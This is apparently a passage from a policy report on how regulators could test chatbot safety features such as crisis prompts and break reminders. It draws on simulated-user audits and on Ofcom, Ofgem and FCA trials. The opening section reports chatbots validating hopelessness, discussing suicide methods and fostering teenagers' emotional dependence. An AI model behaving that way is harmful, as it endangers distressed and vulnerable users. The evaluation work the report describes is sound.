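The researchers also ran the scenarios with and without an added instruction telling the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17, that safety came first and that it should avoid fostering emotional dependence. This is close to a trial of a safety feature, with chatbots in place of people. The failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9% with the instruction. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any copy of the scenario, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a typical conversation. The instruction worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, which matters for crisis prompts because they depend on detecting such signs.

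Like Nepal and colleagues in their audit of 17 chatbots, Mock and colleagues tested the models directly rather than through consumer apps. Staff at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a public body, instead worked with the research organisation FAR.AI to run 960 conversations through the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose chatbots, "without vendor participation". *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes six simulated people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each at two stages: thinking about suicide and planning it.

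The grading model flagged at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopelessness or discussing methods, in 77% to 93% of conversations with the companion apps, depending on the app and character. It did so in 83% of conversations with Grok 4.3, 36% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% with GPT-5.5 and 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply recommended outside help. So the referral that the new laws require may be routine in the big general-purpose models and mostly missing from some companion apps, at least as those apps ran in Singapore in mid-2026.

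The graders have had only light checks. In SAFE-Teen, the grading model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of those judgments concerned only whether a criterion applied. Agreement on how well the chatbot had responded was moderate (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and was measured on just 58 judgments. For the Singapore evaluation, six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours rather than the grader's verdicts on transcripts. Gaps as wide as the one between Replika and Claude Sonnet 5 would probably remain with a better grader, but gaps of a few points might not.

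Even with a better grader, neither study would provide evidence about people. A trial of a crisis prompt would measure whether users accept help, but in SAFE-Teen the researchers told the simulated teenager whether to accept or decline. If they had let the model decide, the result would describe GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that played the teenager, and running another 30,000 conversations would only make that description more precise. Clinicians rated its messages as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them, and a model that writes like a teenager may still not react like one to a late-night break reminder.

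Simulation is most useful for deciding what to test on people. It can show whether a crisis prompt appears when it should, whether a role-play suppresses the notice that the chatbot is an AI, and whether the chatbot follows a break reminder with a message that invites the user to stay. A regulator should fix or drop a version that fails these checks before recruiting anyone to try it.

### Warnings and reporting buttons on a mock video app

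Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications and online-safety regulator, has the most relevant record with mock services. Its *Behavioural insights for online safety* (2022) reports the regulator's first two trials, each with about 2,400 adults recruited by the research agency Kantar Public. Participants imagined they were watching videos at the end of the day and used a working mock-up of a video app, where they could like, comment on, report or skip six short clips. Three clips were neutral, and the others contained Covid misinformation, a fight on a Tube train and offensive language.

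One trial tested warnings before the three harmful clips:

| Arm | Harmful clips skipped |
|---|---|
| No warning | 69% |
| General warning that the clip may be sensitive | 72% |
| Message that other viewers had reported it as sensitive | 75% |
| Specific label, such as "This video contains misinformation" | 74% |

Only the message about other viewers had a statistically significant effect. Its result and the specific label's were one point apart, which is too close to conclude that the message works better.

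"Skipping" covers both refusing a clip at the warning and abandoning it after it started. Ofcom reports how the skips divided between the two, though it urges caution about that analysis. Its figures imply that people who saw the specific label refused about 38% of the harmful clips at the warning, compared with about 24% for people who saw the general warning. If the aim is for people not to see the clip at all, the specific label looks like the best of the three, although it produced a null result on the outcome Ofcom had chosen in advance.

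Participants who chose to watch after a warning also watched for longer. For the misinformation clip, they averaged 73 seconds with the specific label, compared with 48 seconds with no warning. Ofcom takes this as a sign that these viewers had made an informed choice, which may be right. But the warning had already turned away some people who would have stopped watching after a few seconds, so those who stayed can't be compared fairly with the control arm.

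The first version of the paper reported that all three warnings worked. A year later, Ofcom found that the software had recorded some people as watching a whole clip when they had skipped it after liking or commenting on it. After the correction, two of the three effects were no longer statistically significant, and Ofcom reissued the paper with a notice explaining the change. A regulator can make logging errors even on a mock service it fully controls, and it will find a company's own logs harder to check.

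The other trial tested ways to get more people to report harmful clips. In the control arm, where the report button sat behind a menu, about 2% of participants reported any of the three clips. A visible flag icon raised this to about 6%. Adding a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to report a clip they had just disliked or commented on raised it to about 22%. Simplifying the form as well made no further difference (21%).

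The prompt's effect is large by the standards of this field, probably because people saw it right after they showed displeasure. The chatbot equivalent would be a message triggered by what the user has just said, rather than a line of text at the bottom of the screen.

### Defaults and content settings

Ofcom's *Default effects and alert messages* (2023) tested defaults, meaning what happens if the user does nothing. The 2,800 participants used the same mock app in four arms of 700. One arm had no warning, and one had a general warning with buttons to watch or skip the clip. The other two had the same warning with a five-second countdown, after which the clip played automatically in one arm and was skipped automatically in the other.

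Participants skipped 65% of harmful clips with no warning (the control arm), 67% with the plain warning and 65% with auto-play. They skipped 78% with auto-skip, 13 percentage points more than in the control arm, and this was the only significant effect. Auto-play seems to have changed when people skipped, with 16% skipping at the warning compared with 23% for the plain warning, but Ofcom did not test that difference for significance.

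Much of the auto-skip effect came from people who did nothing. At the warning stage, 48% skipped, and for 31% the skip happened automatically when the countdown ended. Some of them may not have understood what was happening. When asked afterwards, only 39% of the auto-skip arm correctly recalled the type of warning they had seen, and 44% thought it had been auto-play. Ofcom attributes this to poor memory, since participants had passed an attention check. But anyone who sat waiting for the clip to play would have counted as a successful skip. Researchers testing chatbot sessions that end unless the user chooses to continue should therefore ask participants, at the time, whether they meant to stop.

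Ofcom then worked with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioural unit that began inside the British government, on settings that filter a social-media feed. Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025), in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?*, recruited 3,500 adults to sign up for a fictional platform called WeConnect. Everyone chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", then browsed 24 posts, of which either twelve or two were sensitive, depending on their choice. At the end they could keep the setting or change it. Five arms varied how the choice looked:

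- The control arm had no option selected in advance and put examples of sensitive content behind a "Learn more" link.
- The default arm had "All content types" already selected.
- The information arm showed the examples on the page.
- Two arms taught the examples in a short interactive tutorial, which people could skip in one arm but not in the other.

The main outcome was whether people kept their first choice. The researchers expected that people steered by a default would be more likely to change their minds after seeing the feed, and better-informed people less likely. But 87% of the control arm kept their choice, and no other arm differed significantly. No arm improved people's ability to recognise sensitive content either, even though only five people in the control arm had clicked "Learn more". When people could skip the tutorial, 73% did.

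Participants' first choices did differ between arms. In the control arm, 24% chose reduced content, compared with 15% when the other option was the default and 29% when the examples were visible. This finding, which Shakhina and colleagues treat as exploratory, suggests that a platform can shift a setting by nine or ten points with a pre-ticked box and that most people will then leave it alone. Participants may have had no strong preference, or one short session with fairly mild posts may have given them little reason to reconsider. A single session on a mock service is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

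### Trials with teenagers

Ofcom and BIT have also run mock-service trials with children, who are the main concern of most chatbot laws. Ofcom's *Using Behavioural Insights to Engage Children with User Support Materials* (2024) is the closest of these to a test of a help prompt. In it, 1,807 children aged 13 to 17 signed up for VidScroll, a mock video app with a help centre that explained the app's rules and safety features.

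With the usual small link, 0.5% of the children opened the help centre. Friendlier wording about keeping "you and everyone else safe online" made no real difference (0.7%). In the third arm, the friendlier wording had its own screen with a large button and a two-second delay before the child could move on, and 35.2% opened the help centre.

Because the third arm combined three changes, we can't tell how much the delay contributed. Changing the wording alone failed, which is easier to interpret and fits the Dutch helpline trial, where tailored text did not lead more people to press the button. Perhaps regulators should focus less on how a crisis prompt is worded and more on whether it interrupts the conversation. But the children were testing an app for a study and had little else to do, so a large button was the most interesting thing on the screen, while a distressed teenager in the middle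 of a conversation has a strong reason to dismiss it.

Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) reports a trial in which 2,403 children of the same ages chose whether VidScroll should recommend harmful content. With neither option selected in advance, 51% chose "Don't recommend". Listing that option first made no significant difference (54%). Selecting it in advance raised the figure to 69%. A fourth arm added a line saying that the content would still be available on the platform, and the figure fell to 63%.

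Ofcom calls that last drop a slight backfire, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. It appeared among boys (68% against 55%) but not girls (70% against 72%), in an analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is a good reason to test reassuring messages before requiring them, but not enough to justify banning them.

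The percentages of children choosing the safer setting are even less certain than the differences between arms. A parent began each session, handed the device to the child and took it back at the end. One child explained choosing the safer setting by saying, "My parent wouldn't approve". The choice also had no consequences, because every child then saw the same eight harmless videos. Ofcom advises placing more confidence in which arm did better than in the percentages. That advice applies to all its mock-service trials and limits their use for a rule whose costs depend on the size of the benefit.

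### Mock trading apps and fake scams

Financial regulators have used the same method to study features that keep people engaged. In *Digital engagement practices*, an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), more than 9,000 consumers traded on a mock app (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024). The control arm got a plain version, and each of the other arms got one added feature. Pop-up notifications about price movements raised the number of trades by 11%, and points towards a £10 prize draw raised it by 12%. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of top traders had no significant effect on trading, and none of the four features made people's final portfolios significantly riskier.

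The study also gave participants a transcription task, and they kept receiving notifications while they worked on it, as they would after closing the real app. A mock test of break reminders needs a similar task, because a person with nothing else to do has no reason to stop chatting.

Experiments on two mock apps can produce very different estimates of an effect's size. In an earlier experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the Canadian province's investment regulator, points of almost no value raised trading by 39%, about three times the FCA's figure for points and a prize draw. The difference doesn't make either figure wrong, because the rewards and trading rules differed, but a regulator can't use either to predict what would happen on a real app. The effect of notifications has at least some support from real trading. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study of the Robinhood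 app in which alerts about price movements of 5% or more increased trading by 25% immediately afterwards.

The FCA used its mock app as one step in a sequence. It first surveyed 3,000 customers of real trading apps and found that those whose apps had more of these features traded more often. Keen traders might have chosen such apps, so the FCA ran the experiment to test whether the features caused more trading. It then studied real customers' trading records in *Playing the market*. Chatbot regulators could follow a similar sequence, since each method covers a weakness of the others.

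The OSC has used mock services to test ways of protecting users as well as ways of tempting them. In the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, more than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six offers on a simulated social-media site, some of them scams. According to the OSC, they put 22% more into scams enhanced with AI than into conventional ones. General advice about scams beforehand cut the money going to fraudulent offers by 10%, and a simulated browser plug-in that flagged risky offers cut it by 31%, according to Lexpert's *New Ontario Securities Commission report warns of increased risk*. The money was imaginary, so people may have been more careless than usual. Still, a specific message at the moment of decision worked better than general advice, which is consistent with the result for Ofcom's reporting prompt.

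Another Ontario trial, described in Investment Executive's *Regulatory intervention can reduce finfluencer influence*, placed 1,465 social-media users in seven groups during a trading simulation. One group saw no posts promoting an asset, another saw the posts alone, and the others saw them with a disclosure or some other countermeasure. With both comparison groups, a regulator can measure how much the posts influence users and how much of that influence a disclosure removes. A chatbot version could compare a neutral companion, a flattering one, and a flattering one with a notice.

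### Recruited people and a real model

Building an imitation chatbot from scratch is hard, but a public body can pay for access to a commercial model and put its own page around it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body with no regulatory powers, did this with GPT-4o. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation and a follow-up two to three weeks later.

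One group talked about hobbies. The other eight discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it knew personal details about the user. The eight groups cover every combination of these three features, so each comparison can use everyone who received advice. This design needs fewer participants than testing each feature in a separate trial.

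About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the share in the problem group from 73.6% to 77.7%. The advice did not lead to a lasting improvement in wellbeing. Right after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower in the problem group than in the hobby group, and by the follow-up the gap had gone.

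The hobby group also showed how many people got worse without taking the chatbot's advice. By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants in each group, including those who had chatted about their hobbies, had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or had got noticeably worse. Without a control group, a newspaper could have reported that one in fifteen users deteriorated after taking advice from a chatbot.

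The trial provides little evidence about safety features because so few replies were potentially harmful. The researchers screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. They later judged that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful and that only 22 participants would have seen one. The extra safety instructions made no detectable difference to that rate, but with so few cases, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A crisis prompt would be hard to test for the same reason, since a general sample having one short conversation would seldom trigger it. Simulated users can trigger it on demand, but testing on them can't show whether it helps people in crisis.

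Longer trials are possible, such as the four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that linked heavier daily use to loneliness. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, combining three forms of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than free choice, but less dependence. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how four weeks of use compares with no use.

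Four weeks is long enough for a habit to start, and a public body could run the same design on a model it pays for. But participants averaged only slightly more than the five-minute daily minimum the researchers asked for, so hardly anyone in a trial like this would ever see California's three-hour reminder.

### The people a panel misses

Most of the studies with people used volunteers, who were usually paid. That alone excludes many of the users legislators have in mind. A teenager who hides a companion chatbot from their parents won't join a trial that requires a parent's consent, and someone who has withdrawn from everything except a chatbot is unlikely to fill in surveys for a panel company.

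Ethical safeguards widen the gap between these trials and real use. Ofcom warned participants in its first trials that they might see violence or extreme views and let them leave, so the people most easily upset, who arguably need warnings most, were probably the first to leave. It also kept self-harm and bullying out of the clips. These decisions were sensible, but because of them no Ofcom trial shows how a message affects someone who is actually distressed.

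A regulator can close part of the gap by advertising for people who already use a companion chatbot for an hour or more a day and following them for several months. It could pay them for completed surveys rather than for time spent chatting, so that the payment doesn't create the habit the trial is measuring. For testing notices that the chatbot is an AI, even a few hundred such users would be more informative than another large sample of the general public.

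A regulator could also test a feature on real chatbots through a browser extension, like the one that marked risky replies in people's ordinary conversations. The extension would add a break reminder or a notice for a randomly chosen half of its users, who would keep their own companions and chat histories. This is probably the closest a public body acting alone could get to a live trial. It would exclude conversations in phone apps and people unwilling to install government software that monitors their chats.

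## Testing on live services: the record of energy and financial regulators

Two British regulators have tested consumer protections on companies' real customers. Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, ran trials covering about a million energy customers to see whether letters could move people off expensive tariffs. The letters led more people to switch, in some trials many more. The FCA, the regulator behind the mock trading app, changed a credit-card sign-up page to see whether people would pay off their debts faster. The new page changed people's choices but had little effect on how much they owed.

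### Ofgem's letter about cheaper deals

British households that never choose an energy deal stay on a default tariff. In 2017 about 60% of customers were on one, paying roughly £300 a year more than the cheapest deal available. After investigating the market, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the energy regulator, Ofgem, look for ways to prompt these customers to switch, using randomized trials where appropriate. Ofgem set up a behavioural unit for this work.

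Tyers, Sweeney and Moon, who worked on the unit's first large trial, describe it in *Harnessing behavioural insights to encourage consumer engagement in the British energy market*. The trial covered 137,876 customers of two suppliers, who had all been on the default tariff for at least a year. One arm got no letter. The other two got a letter naming three cheaper deals from rival companies, with the saving from each calculated from the household's own energy use. The letter carried the supplier's branding in one arm and Ofgem's in the other, but was otherwise identical.

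Within 30 days, 1.0% of customers who received no letter had asked to switch, compared with 2.4% of those who received the Ofgem version and 3.4% of those who received the supplier version. The supplier version thus produced about 24 extra switches per thousand letters. That small effect is still worthwhile for a one-page letter, but a trial of a few hundred people would not have detected it.

People who switched after a letter also saved about £50 more a year than people who switched without one. This finding is weaker, because the letters changed who switched, and Tyers and colleagues could adjust only for how much each customer could save by switching.

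The same supplier-branded letter raised switching by 3.6 percentage points among the first company's customers but by only about 1.2 points among the second's. Larger potential savings at the first company explained only about a quarter of the difference. If Ofgem had tested the letter at only one supplier, the result would have been badly wrong for the other. Chatbot companies' users probably differ at least as much, so a result from a general-purpose chatbot may be a poor guide to the effect on a romantic companion app.

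### Why the supplier's name worked better

The supplier's letter did better, which is a little surprising because the supplier stood to lose the customer. Some of the 91 customers interviewed afterwards found it odd that their own company would advertise its rivals. Many customers had only a vague idea of what Ofgem was. Tyers and colleagues suggest that people recognised the supplier's name, were more likely to open its post, or noticed the letter because it was so unusual.

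A later trial gives some support to the idea about opening post. While sending a series of letters under its own name, Ofgem randomly moved some customers to a new arm in which the last letter came in the supplier's envelope. In that arm, 18.5% of customers switched, compared with 15.0% of those who got Ofgem's envelope throughout. (Ofgem's text gives the gap as 2.5 percentage points, but its chart shows 3.5.) The envelope therefore made a difference, but switching was higher still, at 26.9%, when the letters also carried the supplier's branding.

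If much of the advantage comes from getting a letter opened, it may not carry over to a message already on a user's screen. Unlike an energy company, a chatbot company can also have a companion character deliver the message. Users might take a suggestion to call a helpline more seriously from a character they feel close to, or they might feel the character was getting rid of them. A trial could compare the character's message with a plain notice from the company and one from a public health body.

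### One letter from Ofgem or six from rival suppliers

The CMA had also proposed a database of customers who had been on a default tariff for three years or more, so that rival suppliers could write to them with offers. Ofgem tested this idea on 2,400 people against a simpler alternative, a single letter from Ofgem listing three cheaper deals. *Small Scale Database trial* (Moraiz and Tyers, 2017) reports that over about 14 weeks, 6.8% of the control arm asked to switch, compared with 12.1% of the arm that got Ofgem's letter and 13.4% of the arm that got up to six marketing letters.

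One letter thus did almost as well as six. Customers in both of these arms had first received a letter from their own supplier, saying that it would share their details unless they objected. That letter, which the control arm did not get, may have prompted some people to switch by itself. With about 800 people in each arm, the 1.3-point gap is also well within the range of chance, so the trial can't show which approach was better, only that both beat doing nothing. Some customers described the marketing letters as "intrusive", which is a reason to prefer the single letter if the two work about equally well.

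The switching rate in the database trial's control arm was far higher than the 1.0% in the larger letter trial. The database trial ran for more than three times as long, both suppliers announced price rises during it, and a well-known consumer journalist presented a television programme about switching. The Behavioural Insights Team, which worked on both trials, warns against comparing their results directly. Random assignment within each trial doesn't remove the differences between one winter and the following summer.

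Ofgem's *Check your energy deal* (2018) reports that about 5% of customers switched when Ofgem offered a digital switching service in five Northampton postcodes, against about 3% in a comparison group. Ofgem urged caution about the result because it had not assigned customers to the groups at random. Comparing chatbot users in California with users in a state without a chatbot law would have the same problem.

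### Reminders and easier switching

In 2018 Ofgem tested variations of the letter on around 600,000 customers of five suppliers, including people in debt and people with prepayment meters, whom it had left out before. Ofgem's *Cheaper Market Offer Communication Trial* (2019) reports that 2.9% of the control arm switched, compared with an average of 6.8% across the arms that got a letter or email. Adding the supplier's own cheapest tariff to the list raised switching by 7.6% in relative terms, and using post for everyone, rather than each customer's preferred channel, raised it by 6%. A follow-up reminder raised it by 27% and was the only variation whose effect Ofgem considered substantive.

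Customers who received any of these letters still had to arrange the switch themselves. Ofgem's five "collective switch" trials, which ran from February 2018 to April 2019, removed most of that work. Customers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years received three letters over seven weeks (Ofgem, 2019). The first told them that a deal was coming and let them opt out. The second stated their personal saving on an exclusive tariff, and the third reminded them of the deadline. Meanwhile, their supplier passed their details to energyhelpline, a price-comparison service, so they could switch by giving it a name and postcode.

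In the first trial, 26.9% of customers who got the supplier-branded letters switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. The next two large trials had similar results. They also included a group that got almost the same letters and help but no exclusive tariff, where switching was 5 to 6.5 percentage points lower. Most of the effect therefore came from the letters and the help with switching rather than from the exclusive tariff.

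| Trial | Customers | Switched, control arm | Switched, other arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database trial, 2016–17 | 2,400 | 6.8% | One Ofgem letter 12.1%; up to six marketing letters 13.4% |
| Cheaper offers letter, 2017 | 137,876 | 1.0% | Ofgem brand 2.4%; supplier brand 3.4% |
| Letter variations, 2018 | About 600,000 | 2.9% | Average 6.8%; best version 7.5% |
| First collective switch, 2018 | 55,000 | 2.6% | Ofgem brand 15.0%; supplier brand 26.9% |
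| Second collective switch, 2018 | 105,000 | 3.5% | No exclusive tariff 17.5%; exclusive tariff 24% |
| Third collective switch, 2019 | 105,000 | 4.5% | No exclusive tariff 24.5%; exclusive tariff 29.5% |

The trials differed in length, season and supplier, so the table is not a precise ranking. Still, the supplier-branded collective switch raised switching by 20 percentage points or more in all three large trials, while no single letter raised it by much more than five. People seem much more likely to act when most of the work is done for them than when they are only told what they could do. For a crisis prompt, the equivalent comparison would be between a button that opens a conversation with a helpline counsellor and a phone number that the user has to dial. Ofgem could pass on customers' energy use by default because it is not very sensitive. What someone has just told a chatbot about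 suicide is much more sensitive, so a chatbot version would probably have to ask the user before passing it on.

Six months after the first collective-switch trial, Ofgem sent new letters to some of the customers who had not switched, and 14% of them then switched, compared with 2% of a control arm. Few of those interviewed remembered the earlier letters, and those who did had not minded being contacted again. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots that repeat a referral after a user declines it, but someone who has just declined a helpline is in a different position from someone who forgot a letter about gas prices.

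The trials also exposed practical problems that a chatbot regulator should expect. In the first collective switch, demand overwhelmed energyhelpline's call centre, and Ofgem had to keep the offer open for four extra days. A crisis line could not handle a surge in calls by extending a deadline, so a regulator would have to arrange extra counsellors before testing a prompt that might send it many callers. In the second switch, the supplier sent wrong energy-use data for 19,276 customers, who then received misleading figures for their savings. Ofgem dropped about 30% of the sample because of this error, other errors and ineligible customers. The conclusion still held because the share dropped was almost the same in every arm and the effect was very large, but it might not have held for an effect of one or two points.

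### The credit-card trial

Ofgem wanted customers to take a single step, which the supplier's records would show, whereas the FCA wanted a change that lasted for months. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, studied people who had just opened a credit card online and wanted to set up an automatic monthly payment. The usual page lets customers choose to pay the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance.

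Paying only the minimum clears a debt slowly because the minimum falls with the balance. A person who owes £1,000 at 18.9% interest, spends nothing more and pays only the minimum will need 18 and a half years to clear the debt. Fixing the payment at £25, about the same as the initial minimum, cuts that to about five years. The researchers therefore removed the minimum option from the page for a randomly chosen half of customers, who could still get it by phoning the lender.

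The trial covered 40,708 new cards from one large lender, and the FCA followed the accounts for at least six months:

| Outcome | Control arm | Change with the new page |
|---|---|---|
| Set up automatic minimum payments, by the second statement | 36.9% | Down 27.3 points |
| Paid exactly the minimum, seventh statement | 30.1% | Down 7.1 points |
| Average debt left after payment, seventh statement | £1,963 | Up £4 (range: down £30 to up £38) |

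The new page did very well on the measure in the first row. If nothing else had changed, the shift in automatic payments should have cut debt by about 4.5%, or nearly £90 a card. Even the most favourable end of the range in the last row is only a third of that. Six months is a short time to pay off a debt, but by then customers with the new page had paid only about £7 more in total, an amount too small to distinguish from zero. There was little sign that a benefit would build up later.

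Guttman-Kenney and colleagues found why the expected benefit did not appear. Many customers chose a fixed payment barely above the minimum. As they used their new cards, their balances grew and the minimum rose to meet or exceed the amount they had chosen. By the seventh statement, the new page had put an extra 16.7% of customers on fixed payments, but only an extra 8.6% on fixed payments above the minimum.

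Some customers set up no automatic payment because the option they wanted was missing. The share with any automatic payment fell by about four percentage points, and missed payments rose by 0.4 points, presumably because people forgot to pay. The new page therefore slightly harmed a few of the people it was meant to help.

The rest of the benefit disappeared because customers reduced their manual payments. Among those with an automatic payment, automatic payments rose by an average of £62 over the period, while manual payments fell by £57. These figures are less reliable than those in the table because they exclude people without automatic payments, and the new page had changed which customers had them, but they are consistent with the small change in total payments.

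The most likely reason for these results is that many customers had no money to spare, so a web page could not get them to pay more. Among the 3,753 customers whose bank balances the researchers could see, only 13% had a balance of zero or less on the day before opening the card, but half had fallen to roughly zero at some point in the previous 90 days. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the trial did not show clearly that customers with more cash reduced their debts.

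The FCA's other attempts were no more successful. *The conflict between consumer intentions, beliefs and actions to pay down credit card debt* (2018), by several of the same researchers, reports that adding disclosures to card statements at three lenders had no effect, and that few customers responded to a prompt aimed at people who automatically paid the minimum.

A break reminder could fail in much the same way. Users might see it, end the session and come back ten minutes later, or switch to a different companion app. A regulator that measured only session length would report a success, as the FCA might have done if it had looked only at the sign-up page. And if people talk to a chatbot for hours because they have nobody else to talk to, a reminder does not change that, just as the new sign-up page did not give anyone more money.

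The FCA was able to learn this only because the main lender stayed in the trial. The regulator had invited all card companies to take part voluntarily, and two were willing and able to do so in time. The second lender withdrew after a week because it was worried by how strongly the new page was changing customers' choices. It had only 1,531 cards in the trial by then, too few to measure any effect on debt. If the main lender had also withdrawn, the FCA would have seen a very large effect on a proxy outcome and had no way to find out how little that effect meant.

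### What these trials had that a chatbot lacks

Both regulators worked from a reliable list of customers. An energy account roughly corresponds to a household, and the supplier knows how long each account has been on its tariff, so Ofgem could send its letters to the people it was worried about. A chatbot company can randomize accounts just as easily, but one person may have several accounts, or use the service without logging in, and end up in more than one arm. The company also has no list of isolated users and may not know which users are children. It does know who chats for four hours a day, which is probably the best starting point for selecting users.

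Ofgem's behavioural unit found in its first trials that energy suppliers, though long regulated, held less data than it had assumed (Moon, 2017). Moon's first piece of advice in *working with energy suppliers to conduct RCTs* is "Do not assume anything!" The main lender working with the FCA used code that did not assign customers entirely at random, and the control arm received 526 more customers than the other arm. Adjusting for customers' characteristics made no difference to the results, but the researchers could check this only because they had detailed data on every card.

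The products in these trials also stayed the same. Gas is the same from every supplier, and a credit card works the same way from month to month. Prices changed during several of Ofgem's trials, but they changed for every arm. A chatbot company, by contrast, may replace the underlying model halfway through a trial. Even if it does so for everyone, the new model may respond differently when a user ignores a break reminder or turns down a helpline. The result would then be an average over two products, one of which no longer exists. A regulator could ask the company to keep the model fixed during a short trial, or record which version each user had and repeat the trial after a major update.

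The record of the outcome is the hardest condition to replace in a chatbot trial. Energy suppliers log every request to switch, and lenders log every payment, as part of their ordinary business. Chatbot companies log time and messages faster and in even finer detail, but they have no record of whether a user called a helpline, slept better or felt less alone. A trial would have to ask users about these outcomes or link their accounts to outside records, and many users would not agree to either.

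A chatbot company also cannot see what its users do elsewhere. The FCA used credit reports to check whether the new page had affected people's other cards, and found no sign of this. Ofgem collected data from 19 other suppliers to find out which deals customers had moved to. No comparable record covers a person's use of different chatbots. A regulator would need either data from several companies and a way to recognise the same user in each, or a smaller group of volunteers who let it track all their chatbot use.

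Break reminders come closest to meeting these conditions. A timer triggers them, they can appear for any heavy user, and the company already records total time on its own service, which is a better measure than session length. Crisis prompts are much further from meeting them, because they depend on a detector that may change with the model and on an outcome that occurs on a phone line run by another organization.

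## Why effects shrink between the first study and full rollout

Ofgem's single letters raised switching by roughly one to five percentage points. Published studies of nudges often report larger effects, apparently mainly because weak results tend to stay unpublished. A regulator with only one small published study of a chatbot feature should expect a full rollout to have a considerably smaller effect.

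### Two government units and the academic journals

The best evidence comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which draws on the records of every trial that two American behavioural units ran between 2015 and July 2019. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. In one trial, some members of the armed forces got the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan, while others got a simpler, more personal one. Both units recorded every trial regardless of its result, so the records include trials with disappointing results.

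DellaVigna and Linos kept trials that had random assignment, a clear control arm and a yes-or-no outcome, and left out those that tested financial incentives or changes to defaults. They applied the same rules to the academic trials in two earlier reviews.

| | Behavioural units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (nudges tested) | 126 (241) | 26 (74) |
| People | 23 million | 505,000 |
| Average rate in the control arm | 17.3% | 26.0% |
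| Average effect, percentage points | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Average effect, relative to control | 8.0% | 33.4% |
| Median effect, percentage points | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Median number of people per arm | 10,006 | 484 |
| Effect that the median nudge's trial had an 80% chance of detecting, percentage points | 0.8 | 6.3 |

Half of the government nudges raised the outcome by half a point or less, and a minority of strong ones pulled the average up to 1.4 points. In the researchers' statistical model, 78% of the government trials belong to a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the rest belong to a group averaging about 5 points. A regulator testing a new message should probably expect a very small effect, with some chance of a large one.

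People who know the academic literature tend to expect larger effects. DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academics to guess the average effect in the government trials, and the median guess was 4 points. The median among 28 people who worked in behavioural units was 1.95. The respondents were volunteers recruited through email lists and Twitter, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the academics overestimated, as one would expect of people who had mostly read published results.

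### How small trials and selective publication inflate an average

Suppose a new crisis prompt raises the share of people who press a helpline button from 20% to 22%, and 100 research teams each test it on 500 people per arm. The true effect is 2 percentage points in every trial, but the results vary by chance. With so few people, a result must be about 5 points to be statistically significant, and about 12 teams will get one that large. If only those 12 publish, the average published effect will be 6.3 points, more than three times the true effect, even though every team did its work honestly.

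With 10,000 people per arm, a gap of 1.1 points would be significant. About 93 of the 100 teams would find a gap at least that large, and their results would average 2.1 points. Small trials also don't distort the average if everyone publishes, because the lucky and unlucky results cancel out. The large error appears when trials are small and publication is selective.

Some trials without significant results usually do get published. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that an academic trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with at least one. If one in ten of the 88 teams without a significant result also published, the average published effect would be about 4.2 points, still double the true effect. Some results go unpublished because editors reject them, and others because researchers never write them up.

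The academic trials show signs of such a filter. A result normally counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much chance could move it. DellaVigna and Linos took the strongest result in each academic paper and found nine with ratios between 1.96 and 2.96, but only two between 0.96 and 1.96. The government trials showed no such jump at 1.96.

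They also simulated how the same selection would have changed the government results. The average effect of 1.4 points would have looked like 3.35 if the trials had been as small as the academic ones, and like 2.4 with the units' own large samples.

### How much of the gap each cause explains

Correcting for selective publication lowers the academic average to about 3.9 points, which closes roughly two-thirds of the gap. When DellaVigna and Linos also accounted for the kind of nudge in each trial, selective publication explained 77% of the gap and the kind of nudge about 20%. In summary, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power.

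The academic and government nudges differed a good deal. In 28% of the academic ones, somebody spoke to people in person, and these had an average effect of 14.8 points. Fewer than 1% of the government nudges involved personal contact, because the units mostly sent emails, letters and postcards. Academic researchers also redesigned the choice itself more often. Having academics on the team seems to have made no difference, since federal trials involving university faculty had an average effect of only 1.0 point.

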